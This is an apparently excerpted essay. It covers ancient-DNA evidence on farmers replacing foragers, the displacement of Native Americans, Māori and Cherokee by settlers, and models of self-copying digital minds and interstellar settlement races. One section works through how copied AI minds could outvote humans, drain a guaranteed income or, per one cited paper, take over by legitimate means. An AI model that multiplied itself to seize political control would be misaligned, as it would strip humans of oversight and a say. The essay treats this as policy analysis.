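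### How far farmers replaced foragers

Ancient DNA shows how much of a later population's ancestry came from the people who lived there before. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) report in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* that arriving farmers replaced 70–100% of local ancestry across most of Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* finds that the large shifts in ancestry occurred west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic.

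A high share of farmer ancestry can arise without farmers killing most of the foragers. If farmers settled a region at five times the foragers' density and every forager peacefully joined them, foragers would contribute only one sixth of the later population's ancestry, or about 17%. Forager ancestry in mixed farming populations averaged around 20%, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*.

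The match is only suggestive, because ancestry doesn't reliably show how many foragers joined the farmers. Farmers carry forager ancestry with them as they move on, and add more at each stop. Tsoupas and colleagues cite simulations in which a mixing rate of 5% at each stage eventually produces populations with 50% forager ancestry.

Tsoupas and colleagues compared simulations of the spread of farming with the genomes of 67 people who lived between north-western Anatolia and central Europe. The simulations that fitted best had almost no mixing between farmers and foragers when farmers first arrived, and a mixing rate of about 5% later. They also had little competition, as if the two groups shared only about a fifth of their resources. Farmers may have settled on soils that foragers seldom used, which would help explain why the two groups lived near each other for centuries in parts of central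 Europe.

In Denmark, foragers remained for more than 1,000 years after farming reached central Europe, perhaps because rich fishing supported a dense population that could defend itself. Then, about 5,900 years ago, farmers abruptly replaced them. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that only some of the later farmers had ancestry from the local foragers, and in those it was less than about 10%. One man with forager ancestry ate a farmer's diet and was buried at Dragsholm with a farmer's grave goods, so at least a few locals changed their way of life. Allentoft and colleagues say they don't know how the rest disappeared.

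The Danish result also shows that the speed of farming's advance is a limited guide to how people behaved. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, had concluded from the dates of sites that farming spread through northern Europe mainly because foragers adopted it. In Denmark, at least, the DNA evidence suggests that newcomers brought it.

Foragers fared much better in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. Olalde and colleagues found that people there still had about 50% forager ancestry some 3,000 years after the share had fallen much lower in most of Europe. They kept hunting and fishing while adding some farming. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men studied had male-line ancestry typical of foragers, but 50 of 71 people had female-line ancestry typical of farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined the foragers,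 though DNA can't show whether they came by choice, by arranged marriage or as captives.

These foragers probably lasted because their land didn't suit the farming of the time. The marshes protected them roughly as secure property rights would protect a slow-growing community under a free-association framework. The foragers kept their territory and could borrow from their neighbours without being outnumbered at home.

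The farmers' success did not last either. In Denmark, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea almost completely replaced them after about 1,000 years. Allentoft and colleagues mention violence as well as plague, which may have reduced the farming population before the newcomers arrived. Around the lower Rhine and Meuse, a population with only 13–18% local ancestry formed after 2500 BC, and its descendants replaced at least 90% of the ancestry of Britain's farmers. Communities that gain the most from one way of life may later be replaced by people with another, for reasons that may have little to do with their growth rate.

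### Did competition impose farming?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the AI governance researcher Guive Assadi uses the rise of farming as his main example of a change that competition caused without anyone choosing it. He argues that farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi thinks most people would have rejected this outcome if they could have decided together, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it.

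The evidence on health comes mainly from skeletons. Assadi cites reviews by Clark Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009), which report that tooth decay, infections and signs of poor nutrition often became more common when people took up farming. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. The first farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than earlier foragers after accounting for genetic differences, which suggests worse food or more illness in childhood.

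Critics such as Wood, Milner and colleagues, in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), point out that skeletons can mislead. Many diseases mark the bones only if the patient survives for some time, so a skeleton with marks may belong to someone strong enough to live for years, while someone who died quickly may have left a skeleton without any. A cemetery full of young people may reflect a high birth rate rather than a high death rate. The height comparison avoids some of these problems, but height is only one aspect of health, and the difference was barely large enough to rule out chance.

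Even if farmers were less healthy, their way of life could still have spread because they left more descendants.

In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Assadi cautiously calls his account plausible and notes that no memoirs survive in which people explain why they became farmers. He also allows that farming may have been the better life, in which case an unchosen process had a good result. His main concern is whether people could choose at all. He thinks a world government, strong coordination or strong defences could give people in the future that ability.

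His account only partly fits the growth objection, because the farmers he describes win partly by fighting. Tsoupas and colleagues infer that competition was low in central Europe, which suggests that fighting over land may have mattered less there than he supposes. But individual choices can also lead to an outcome that few would have chosen. A forager whose hunting grounds are shrinking may sensibly start to farm, even if he wishes that none of his neighbours had. Free association would protect his right to decide, but it wouldn't restore the choice he had before his neighbours started farming.

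### British and American settlers

The causes of displacement are easier to separate in the settler expansions, which left written records. The historian James Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), puts the number of English speakers at about 12 million in 1780 and 200 million in 1930, average growth of just under 2% a year. He attributes this to cheaper mass transport, a new enthusiasm for emigration and a series of speculative booms, and rejects the idea that English speakers had superior institutions or culture. During a boom, money and migrants poured into a frontier region, and its population could double within ten years. Belich argues that indigenous peoples had often coped with slower colonization, but that these surges overwhelmed them.

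The following figures are rounded, and those for Native Americans in 1800 and Māori in 1840 are estimates. The Native American estimate comes from the scholar Russell Thornton.

| | Indigenous people | Everyone else | Indigenous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1800 | 600,000 | 5.3 million | 10% |
| United States, 1900 | 240,000 | 76 million | 0.3% |
| New Zealand, 1840 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 98% |
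| New Zealand, 1896 | 42,000 | 700,000 | 6% |

If the number of Native Americans had stayed at 600,000, their share of the population would still have dropped from 10% to 0.8%. If the number of Māori had also stayed constant, their share would have dropped to about 10%. Most of the fall in share therefore came from the growth of everyone else. That growth doesn't directly explain why the indigenous populations shrank by about half or more.

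Most of the early population growth in the United States came from births. White women had about seven children on average in 1800, and the whole population doubled roughly every 23 years between 1790 and 1860. In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind* (1751), Benjamin Franklin had attributed such growth to cheap land, which meant people could afford to marry young and raise large families. He also saw that the land might be taken from Native people, and praised a ruler who "removes the Natives to give his own People Room". Displacement thus contributed to the high birth rate, which in turn contributed to further displacement.

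Immigration mattered more in New Zealand. The settler population there grew from about 2,000 in 1840 to nearly half a million in 1881, or about 14% a year, several times faster than births alone could have achieved. In the United States, immigration became a major source of growth from the 1840s. Many immigrants arrived speaking no English but had children who did, so the settler societies also grew by absorbing people from other societies.

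**Disease** could reduce indigenous numbers without anyone intending it. Smallpox, measles and influenza killed people who had little or no immunity, sometimes before settlers reached them. Introduced disease was the main cause of the Māori decline. But hunger, crowding and forced moves make epidemics deadlier, so not all of these deaths were accidents of contact.

Settlers and their governments acquired much of the land through laws and court rulings. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that Native nations could sell their land only to the government. An 1887 act let the government divide reservations into individual plots and open the rest to settlers. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. New Zealand's government confiscated more than a million hectares after the wars of the 1860s, and its Native Land Court converted communal ownership into individual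 titles that were easier to buy. Some sales were formally voluntary, but the government had changed the rules so that individuals could sell parts of what a community had owned jointly.

**Violence** was most extreme in places such as California. The historian Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), estimates that the state's Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873. He counts at least 9,500 people killed by settlers, militias and soldiers. Many more died from disease, starvation and the forced labour that state law permitted.

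### The Cherokee

The Cherokee case shows most clearly that growth by itself had limits. By the 1820s the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. Their population in the region grew by 2% a year, from about 13,600 in 1825 to 16,500 in 1835. The population of Georgia, which claimed much of their land, grew by about 4% a year in the 1820s.

At those rates, the Cherokee would have become a shrinking share of the region's population, but they could have stayed where they were and kept growing in number. Instead, Georgia extended its laws over their territory and gave out their land by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the state ignored the ruling and the federal government did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the remaining Cherokee and sent them west. Estimates of the deaths vary,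 but a common one is about 4,000.

Growth contributed to this outcome by increasing the demand for land and giving the settlers political power. The act that authorized the removals passed the House of Representatives by 102 votes to 97 in 1830. States with more people had more seats in the House, and the Cherokee had none. Bostrom warned of the same danger for any group whose share has become small.

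### What a ban on force would have changed

An enforced ban on force would have stopped the removal of the Cherokee, the killings in California and the confiscations in New Zealand. Settlers could still have had large families and invited migrants, so the indigenous share of the population would probably still have fallen. But they would have had to buy land from owners who were free to refuse, which would have made it more expensive and slowed the growth that cheap land encouraged.

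Nobody can calculate how much slower expansion would have been without force, which is one reason these expansions can't serve as tests of free association. Settlers and indigenous people also differed in weapons and immunity, and indigenous people often had no vote and little protection in court. In prehistoric Europe, where incoming farmers may have relied more on population growth, nobody knows how often they also used force. People with many different values can adopt farming, so its spread doesn't show that expansionist values outcompete others.

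Indigenous populations have also recovered. Māori made up about 18% of New Zealanders in the 2023 census, three times their share in 1896, largely because of better health and high birth rates after the epidemics. But Indigenous people have not regained most of the land they lost, which suggests that an early advantage in territory can outlast one in numbers.

A ban on force also does not settle who owned the land to begin with. John Locke, whose theory of property Nozick adapted, held that people acquire land by working it, and he treated much of America as unclaimed because its inhabitants hunted there and did not farm. British authorities in Australia likewise treated the continent as land without owners, a doctrine the country's High Court rejected only in 1992. If only farming establishes ownership, farmers who fence off hunting grounds take nothing that belongs to anyone, and foragers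 who pull down the fences are using force. If hunting and fishing also establish ownership, the farmers are trespassing. A framework that forbids all force could therefore still let farmers displace foragers if it counts only farming as a claim to land.

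## Who would hold power if minds could be copied?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an AI system or an upload, a computer model of a particular person's brain that acts as that person would. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being, and nobody knows whether any existing AI system has a mind. But anyone who had a digital mind and a spare computer could make a second mind by copying the first, so a population of digital minds might double in days. The population of the United States took about 23 years to double while settlers were taking over the continent.

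### Copies need no childhood

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how copying would affect population growth. A copy of a trained lawyer is already trained, so it can start earning money and paying for more copies almost immediately. Hanson expected uploads to multiply as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, provided someone paid. Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days or less.

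Copying also makes inheritance far more reliable. The growth objection depends on communities passing on their values, and even the Amish lose up to 15% of their children. A copy starts with all of the original's values, though it may change its mind later. Hanson supposes that an upload with a million copies would try harder to differ from the others, including in its values. A family of copies might therefore eventually split into factions, but it could become very large first.

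### Thirty doublings

Suppose that one digital mind and all its copies copy themselves once a day, and that each copy gets a vote. After 30 days there would be more than a billion of them. In a country with 200 million human voters, the humans would lose their majority in four weeks.

| Day | Copies | Copies' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0005% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.5% |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 14% |
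| 28 | 268 million | 57% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 84% |

A legislature that waited until the copies had 1% of the vote would have about a week left to change the rules.

In practice the copies would run out of computers long before that. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of experts (Caviola and Saad, 2025), reports an estimate that a digital mind would need about as much computing as a human brain, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, can do about that many. At $25,000 a chip, a billion copies would cost about $27 trillion, nearly a quarter of what the world economy produces in a year. A mind with $1 million to spend could afford 40 copies, a number it would reach in five or six doublings.

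After that, growth depends on what the copies earn. If each copy can save enough in a year to buy another computer, the population doubles annually, and the thirty doublings take 30 years. The Amish, who double about every 20 years, would need 600 years.

Cheaper computing would speed this up. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms triple what each unit of it can do. If both trends applied to running digital minds, their numbers could double about every three months. Growth may be slower than that, because developers have scaled up training partly by increasing their spending, which can't continue indefinitely. But a company that had just trained its first digital mind could use the same hardware to run thousands or even millions of copies at once, and starting with a million would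 skip the first 20 doublings.

The cost of computing also limits votes less than it limits population, because a voter only has to exist on election day. If a suitable computer rents for $2 an hour, and polling stations accept anyone who turns up, a million voters who each run for an hour would cost $2 million, or $2 per vote. Requiring voters to have existed for a year would raise the cost to about $17,500 per vote.

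### What copying does to wages

Hanson illustrates the effect on wages with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. If someone offered to lend the money for a copy, she might well agree, provided the copy could repay the loan and still earn enough to find its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until contract lawyers earn no more than the lowest wage she would accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, and many of those who remain are copies of her. Hanson thinks a few such uploads would be enough to cause this, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages up.

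He later told Gizmodo that the wage equals the cost of hardware for one brain, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million, a family of ten copies has to earn back $100,000 per copy and a family of a million only $1, so large families can undercut small ones.

Low wages would also favor uploads who are capable, willing to work for very little, and value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they are the most likely to repay. Uploads who copy themselves just because they like having copies around would multiply at first, but Hanson expects them to lose out in the long run to those who invest more carefully. Reproduction would then depend on accumulating wealth, which merges two of the growth channels.

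According to Econlib, Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence has failed badly for biological humans, but would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. Hanson was fairly optimistic about this, since total wealth would grow and people who owned shares in firms that lend to uploads could gain more from those shares than they lost in wages. People without assets would fare much worse, because a wage that covers an upload's computer may not cover a person's food and housing. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that AI in general could push wages down until they barely keep a worker alive, if production needs something scarce that investment can't quickly supply.

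Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, but the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought the first digital minds would more likely be AI systems. AI systems could lower wages in the same way. However, an upload brings values from its earlier life, while a company that builds an AI system can try to choose the system's values. If it succeeds, copying will spread those values and increase the power of whoever owns the hardware.

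### A guaranteed income, and who could claim it

Bostrom argues that a guaranteed-income program meant to offset falling wages would quickly go bankrupt, no matter how fast the economy grew, if it covered uploads and they could copy themselves without limit.

Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million people $10,000 a year, or $1 trillion in total. It then admits a million uploads, who each cost $500 a year to run and whose numbers double every month. After ten months there are about a billion uploads, and an equal share of the budget is only $890 a year, which is enough for an upload to live on but not a human. Each new copy brings in $390 more than it costs, so the programme gives uploads a reason to keep copying themselves. Doubling the budget would delay this outcome by about a month.

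Dividing the money by need would not protect the humans either. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the same sum might buy a digital mind a year of life and a human a day. They also describe digital minds that could get far more well-being than any human from the same resources, perhaps because they think faster or feel more intense pleasure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper does not distinguish the case where a single mind has a stronger claim than any human from the case where many ordinary minds have a stronger claim because of their numbers. The growth objection needs only the second case, which requires nothing unusual except copying.

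### Equal votes

Shulman and Bostrom argue that three widely accepted principles would conflict: equal access to benefits, equal votes, and the freedom to reproduce. If digital minds had all three, they could become a huge majority and take control of taxes, benefits and property law.

A free-association framework could protect its basic rules from ordinary majorities, as constitutions do. The copies could then outnumber everyone else and still be unable to legalize conquest or abolish the right to leave. But somebody has to interpret and amend those rules, and if voters choose those people, a large enough majority could still change the rules.

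One option is to reserve political power for humans, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. They propose that two beings who function the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. To test a restriction on digital minds, they ask whether humans would accept it if humans had the same abilities. For example, if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how often they did it.

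In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of minds. A reply, *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, calls the propositions the working outline of an abandoned book.

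### Dividing the vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share her vote with them. If a woman with one vote makes 999 copies, each of the thousand would get a thousandth of a vote, so copying herself would not increase their combined voting power.

Dividing one person's vote among her thousand copies seems fair on the first day, when the copies agree about nearly everything. After 50 years they may have different jobs, friends and politics, yet each has a thousandth of the influence of a neighbour who never copied herself. The copies did not choose this, although they remember deciding to make copies. Giving them full votes after 18 years, as many countries do with children, would only postpone the problem, since a billion copies made this month would all gain full votes in the same month.

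The rule is also hard to apply to minds that aren't exact copies. A company might train a million slightly different AI systems, but it has no vote to share with them. *Artificial Persons (2026)* raises the deeper difficulty that there may be no clear answer to how many persons an AI system contains if it can copy itself at will and merge with its copies or with other systems.

### Requiring an endowment

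Another suggestion is to require anyone who creates a mind to first post a bond large enough to meet its needs. At a 5% return, a $10,000 bond would indefinitely support an upload that costs $500 a year. This would protect the guaranteed income, because new minds would arrive with their own means of support.

A bond would do much less to protect elections. Endowing 200 million voters would cost $2 trillion, which no individual could pay but a government or a group of large companies perhaps could. The money would also keep earning returns for the copies after they had voted. A bond therefore favours communities that are already rich. It could also prove too small if growing numbers of digital minds pushed up the price of electricity and hardware.

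### Licensing copies

A government could instead issue a limited number of permits for new minds. This would deal with both votes and benefits, but only if the government could detect unlicensed copying. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to govern what happens on any computer that could run a mind, including private ones. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then forgets the search. This oversight would still go far beyond what Nozick's minimal state could do, and the officials who issued permits would influence which communities grew.

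Hanson doubted that bans would work, since some country would allow uploads or somebody would copy them in secret. He also thought delay could make things worse, because cheaper hardware would let the first few uploads fill most jobs before others could compete. He preferred to tax uploads and copies to compensate the people who lost out. But he noted that this would transfer money from individually poor copies to relatively rich people, and warned that especially heavy taxes might provoke the copies to revolt.

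### Protection without a vote

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds could have the same moral status as humans without the same political power. For example, illegally mass-produced minds might have less influence than other minds like them, so that nobody would gain by making more. They would still be protected from cruelty.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment (2025)* makes the main objection using an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and people look after her welfare only when doing so benefits them. The paper argues that this treatment plausibly wrongs her, because she has a strong interest in having a say in arrangements that affect her. Denying votes to illegal copies would also penalize them for what their makers did. And protection that depends on other people's votes may not last, as the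 removal of the Cherokee showed.

Digital minds might instead have economic rights, which could let them buy most of the land even if they can't vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* suggests there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by legitimate means.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans, who could still live extremely well because digital minds would make the world much richer. To keep the majority from taking the rest, they suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Many people would object to engineering a child's desires in this way, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences. If they are right, the people who choose those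 preferences would hold much of the power, even if every mind had an equal vote.

### What experts and the public expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They asked only about computer systems that have subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

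The respondents then had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040. Their median estimates were that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Going from 1,000 to a billion in four years means doubling about every two and a half months. That is much slower than doubling daily, but about 100 times as fast as the Amish population doubles. A few respondents expected far slower growth, so the average estimate for reaching a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

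The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. The median estimate of the chance that the issue would be among the five most contentious in American politics was 37.5%. They caution that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

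*The Sentience Readiness Index (2026)* cites a national survey in which one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. According to *Beyond Mimicry (2025)*, the survey covered 3,500 people between 2021 and 2023, and 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Someone can consistently support both the ban and legal rights if they oppose creating such beings but want to protect any that exist. However, the survey is now several years old, and people who support legal rights for sentient AI may not support giving it the vote.

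Lawyers and AI experts disagree too. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports little support among American judges for giving AI systems the kind of legal personhood that corporations have. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who fear that rights could prevent people from switching off a dangerous system.

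### Does any AI system have interests?

Nobody knows whether any present AI system can be benefited or harmed. Bostrom and Shulman say that it isn't obvious whether current systems are conscious to some degree, and that researchers disagree about what would settle this. Alexander and Simon judge that current language models don't meet the leading criteria for personhood, which include sentience and the capacity for self-governance. Both views could be right, since a being can have some interests without being a person, as many animals do.

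Asking the systems whether they have feelings is little help, because developers can train them to say either yes or no. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of systems to be systematically wrong about themselves, but in a very large population that could still be a great many systems. Giving votes to systems that have no interests would hand power to the people who make them, but if systems that do have interests were denied votes, most of the population could be left without a say.

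It is unclear how to count AI minds. One respondent wondered whether all the copies of a model running in a company's data centres might share a single experience, while another thought it plausible that many small experiences were scattered across separate moments. If each mind had one vote, the same model might have one vote or billions, depending on how its minds were counted.

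## What happens if unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first?

Digital minds that kept copying themselves would eventually run short of matter and energy near Earth, but there is far more around other stars. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives there, so a community could claim a star without forcing anyone off it. Nozick's framework would permit this as long as the claim left nobody worse off than if the star had stayed unowned. But a central authority could hardly police settlers many light years away, and if nobody enforces claims to empty stars, each one goes to whoever gets there first.

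In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out which settlers would win a race for unclaimed stars. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but he also offered the model as a way to think about humanity's descendants.

### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with a few oases, such as stars, where settlers can find resources. Settlers travel between oases in "seeds", which are craft that can start a colony when they land. The colony grows and then launches seeds of its own.

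He makes four main assumptions:

- Settlers have different values, or values that can change.
- Colonies are independent enough to act on their values.
- Nobody can enforce a title to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.
- The race lasts long enough for selection to determine how settlers at the frontier behave.

He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same technology, so nobody can win by inventing a better ship.

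Three quantities determine how well a colony does. R is the resources it has gathered by the time it launches, after paying for the launching equipment. C is the cost of one seed, so the colony can launch R/C of them. A, the mortality, is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. The average number of seeds that survive, which Hanson calls generational growth, is

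G = R/(C × A)

A colony with 10,000 units of resources and seeds that cost 10 units each can launch 1,000 seeds. If one in 250 survives, G is 4, and the number of colonies quadruples in a generation as long as all four survivors find empty oases. Staying longer before launching raises R, and flying farther raises A.

### Why only one seed survives

One might expect the settlers with the highest G to win, since they multiply fastest. But Hanson shows that they lose the frontier to settlers who move faster. At a stable leading edge, settlers choose how long to stay and how far and fast to fly so as to maximize

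x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from one colony to the next, and T is the time between landings, including the stay and the flight.

If G were below 1, the line of colonies would die out. But G can't stay above 1 either. Suppose settlers at the edge have a G of 2. Some of them could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would claim the next oases first, leaving the others behind the edge. Settlers can keep gaining ground this way until G falls to 1, when on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

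To illustrate the trade-off, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of those remaining fail every 10 light years. Suppose also that a colony needs 50 years to build its launching equipment and that its growth slows as it uses up the oasis.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
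| 100 | 16 | 40 light years | 180 | 22% |
| 200 | 1,024 | 100 light years | 400 | 25% |
| 400 | 16,384 | 140 light years | 680 | 21% |

Of these three strategies, staying 200 years is the fastest. Suppose another colony also launches 1,024 seeds after 200 years, but sends them only 90 light years. Two survive instead of one, so it has twice as many descendants. But it advances at 23.7% of light speed, so it falls another 13 light years behind the leaders every 1,000 years. More and more of its extra seeds arrive after somebody else has taken the best oases.

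Tougher seeds are valuable in this race. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it turns a survival chance of one in a trillion into one in a million. A million seeds with half the risk, or a thousand with a quarter of it, therefore yield as many survivors on average as a trillion plain seeds. Hanson's settlers would put up to a million times as many resources into each seed to halve the risk once. Whether they make plain seeds or fewer tough ones, they use what they have gathered to make seeds, nearly all of which perish.

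### Those who fall behind

Some settlers at the edge have bad luck and land late. They find more of the oases ahead occupied, so they try poorer ones and stay longer before launching again. Hanson assumes they keep the preferences of their ancestors at the edge, and therefore hurry to catch up. They would reject a slow project such as collecting most of a star's light, even if it eventually produced far more than they could gather quickly.

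He therefore expects the region behind the frontier to contain few people and much unused starlight, gas and dust. He compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks.

These leftovers could support slower communities. Hanson mentions that a second wave of settlers, with different preferences, might live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first. If both waves start from the same place and the second moves at 79% of the first one's speed, it will have reached about half the volume that the first has, because 0.79 cubed is about a half. He doesn't model such waves in detail, and says this may be the most serious gap in his analysis.

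### Those who stay

Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life at the edge. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Colonies grow as fast as they can, regardless of what happens to the oasis after the seeds have gone, and devote few resources to anything that doesn't help them move faster. Hanson thinks the settlers could still find value and happiness in their lives. He also says it's hard to predict their music, their languages or even their kinds of minds. Selection for speed constrains how they use resources, but a community could presumably keep its hymns if singing them took almost none.

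The chapter also describes an alternative in which a launch doesn't use up everything behind the frontier. A few colonists can then remain, give up the race and develop the oasis. They can send seeds to deserted oases nearby, and the region soon fills with people. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one, so the first people to stay can hold it indefinitely. Most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so these people and their descendants would own most of what anyone owns.

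The race selects against leaving people behind, but only weakly. In the example above, a colony that leaves 1% of its resources with those who stay can launch 1,014 seeds instead of 1,024, which lowers its average speed by about 0.07%. By the time the leaders have crossed 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the colony's descendants would be about 70 light years behind, less than the length of one flight. Luck could easily outweigh this disadvantage. Hanson therefore calls the strategies of those who stay "somewhat arbitrary".

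Expansionist values could prevail at the frontier without determining how people live in most of the settled territory. But everyone who stays in that territory descends from settlers who were once at the frontier. A community that never joined the race for unclaimed stars would get none of this territory, even if the current owners cared little about expansion.

Hanson suggests that intense competition could also favour lines of settlers who cooperate by not sending seeds to the same oasis and by working together to keep outsiders away. This resembles the favouritism in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, where agents helped only their own kind.

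### When rules can still reach the settlers

Hanson doesn't think this future is inevitable, but he estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. For selection to occur, settlers' values would have to vary and stay fairly stable across many generations. A strong central government could prevent it by keeping all settlers' values nearly the same for a million years, though this would also end the variety that free association is meant to protect.

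Less drastic rules would have to come early. According to Hanson, the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later ships come from a richer society with better technology, so they can overtake settlers who break the rules. Once growth and innovation slow down, threats and rewards from home can't reach settlers with a large enough lead. So if a framework guaranteed the right to leave a community, its rules on how people could use that right would have to be in place before the first settlers got out of reach.

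### Long flights and few generations

The selection Hanson describes needs many generations. In the example, settlers fly 100 light years at a time, so crossing the Milky Way takes about 1,000 generations. His 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in a single voyage.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers self-copying probes that can travel between galaxies. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described how a civilization could use a small fraction of one solar system to send such probes directly to every galaxy it could ever reach. The probes would then repeat the process to settle the stars inside each galaxy, so the whole expansion would take two rounds of launches.

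Two generations leave little time for selection. Suppose one type of settler makes up 1% of the total and founds 10% more colonies per generation than everyone else. Its share would be 1.2% after two generations, and it would need about 48 generations to reach half. Long-range probes would therefore mostly spread the values their senders already had.

But the first launch also selects severely among communities, because only those that send probes get any galaxies. Long flights remove the pressure on settlers to become more expansionist over time, but communities willing to expand still start with an advantage. That advantage may be small if, as Carl Shulman has argued, communities with quite different aims would also want to launch.

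Wealth also matters. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything. It can use its extra resources to send a faster probe to each of its rival's targets. The poorer group's best chance is to launch in secret or gamble on risky probes.

A rich group can still arrive second if it leaves too early. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years to fly there directly, but if it first collects resources nearby, it can build faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have used the same strategy, and Sandberg calls not doing so a major mistake.

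### What speed costs

How much a race would burn depends partly on the price of going faster. The energy needed to speed up a probe rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Sandberg imagines a civilization that can turn matter into energy with no losses. If it makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to power them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light.

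| Share of matter made into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years to travel 1 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 1,155,000 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 1,005,000 |
| 1% | 99.995% | 1,000,050 |

Going from the first row to the second means building a fifth as many probes and saves about 150,000 years. Going from the second to the third means building a tenth as many and saves only about 5,000. But if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, a 5,000-year lead may be worth almost any sacrifice, so diminishing returns alone don't end the race.

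Physical limits might stop groups from spending ever more energy on faster probes. Near light speed, a dust grain explodes on impact and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation. A probe must also carry fuel to slow down. Even with a perfect rocket, it has to weigh nearly four times as much as its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and about 20 times as much to stop from 99.5%. Once every group's probes are as fast as they can safely be, more energy no longer gives any group a lead in speed. A group could still launch more probes in the hope that one arrives first.

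Sandberg concludes that expansion would consume only a very small part of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. He estimates that one solar system contains enough matter to send about 540 billion tonnes of probes, at 96% of light speed, to each of the million billion stars in a supercluster of galaxies.

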